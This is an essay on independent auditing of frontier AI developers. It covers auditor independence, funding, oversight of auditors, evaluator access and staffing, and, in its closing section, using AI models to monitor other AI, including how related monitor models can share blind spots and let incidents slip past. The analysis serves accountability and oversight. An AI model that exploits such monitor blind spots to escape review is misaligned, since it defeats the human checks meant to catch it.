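The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment with 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of random assignment.

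Checking an AI developer takes more judgement than measuring smoke, and few auditors are qualified to do it, but a regulator could still choose one at random from a list of those who are. The money would be easy to find. To use invented figures, if developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million, enough for about ten level 2 audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or large business customers could pay instead. They do not recommend a particular method, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

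They also want a body to audit the auditors. The United States created one for accountants in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An AI version could repeat a sample of audits, with the same access the original auditors had, and withdraw the accreditation of careless auditors. It would need some of the same scarce experts that the auditors need.

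Honest auditors also need legal protection. A developer could sue a small auditor over a critical report that hurt the developer's share price, so Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, federally funded research centres would assess AI systems without taking money from developers. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would make the final decision. The centres would still depend on the government, however, and Anthropic might reasonably doubt the neutrality of an assessor chosen by the department that had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

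### Time, access and staff

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Low query limits slow the work, and a developer may update the model halfway through and make the earlier results useless. Evaluators rarely see training data or a model's internal workings. They usually work under confidential contracts, and may hesitate to criticise a company whose permission they need to test its next model.

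According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's proposed federal law would give evaluators access to a company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. They would publish a review of whether the report was sound and its redactions justified. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely. The law would not have forced Anthropic to publish the evidence it removed from METR's October assessment, but any evaluator would have had to comment on the removal.

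Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. If a level 2 audit takes ten people four months, auditing ten developers once a year would occupy about 33 people full time, which is manageable. Auditing 50 releases a year in the same depth would take about 167 people, a large part of the workforce. This is a practical reason to audit companies thoroughly once a year and use quicker checks for each release.

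No one regularly publishes a count of auditors, so it is hard to say whether their number is growing as fast as the number of models. New specialists take years to train, while developers release new models every few months. The EU's Code of Practice already allows for a shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if the developer can find a qualified assessor. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies could not process all the applications in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028.

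### Using AI to check AI

AI tools could take over some of the auditors' work. They can rerun tests, read millions of transcripts and detect when a developer has quietly changed a model. They might also summarise documents too sensitive for an auditor to see directly. People would still need to interview staff and judge a company's culture.

METR used such tools to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. That is about the price of a level 1 audit. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Free credits make a thorough investigation affordable, but they leave the investigator dependent on the company under investigation.

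Related models may also overlook the same things. Suppose two models each miss 10% of serious incidents. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of incidents will get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, 5% will. People can check a random sample of the transcripts that the models cleared, but even if they read 300 and find nothing, there could still be 10,000 missed incidents in a million transcripts. Using a model from another developer should reduce the shared errors, but the company under audit would have to let a competitor's model read its records.
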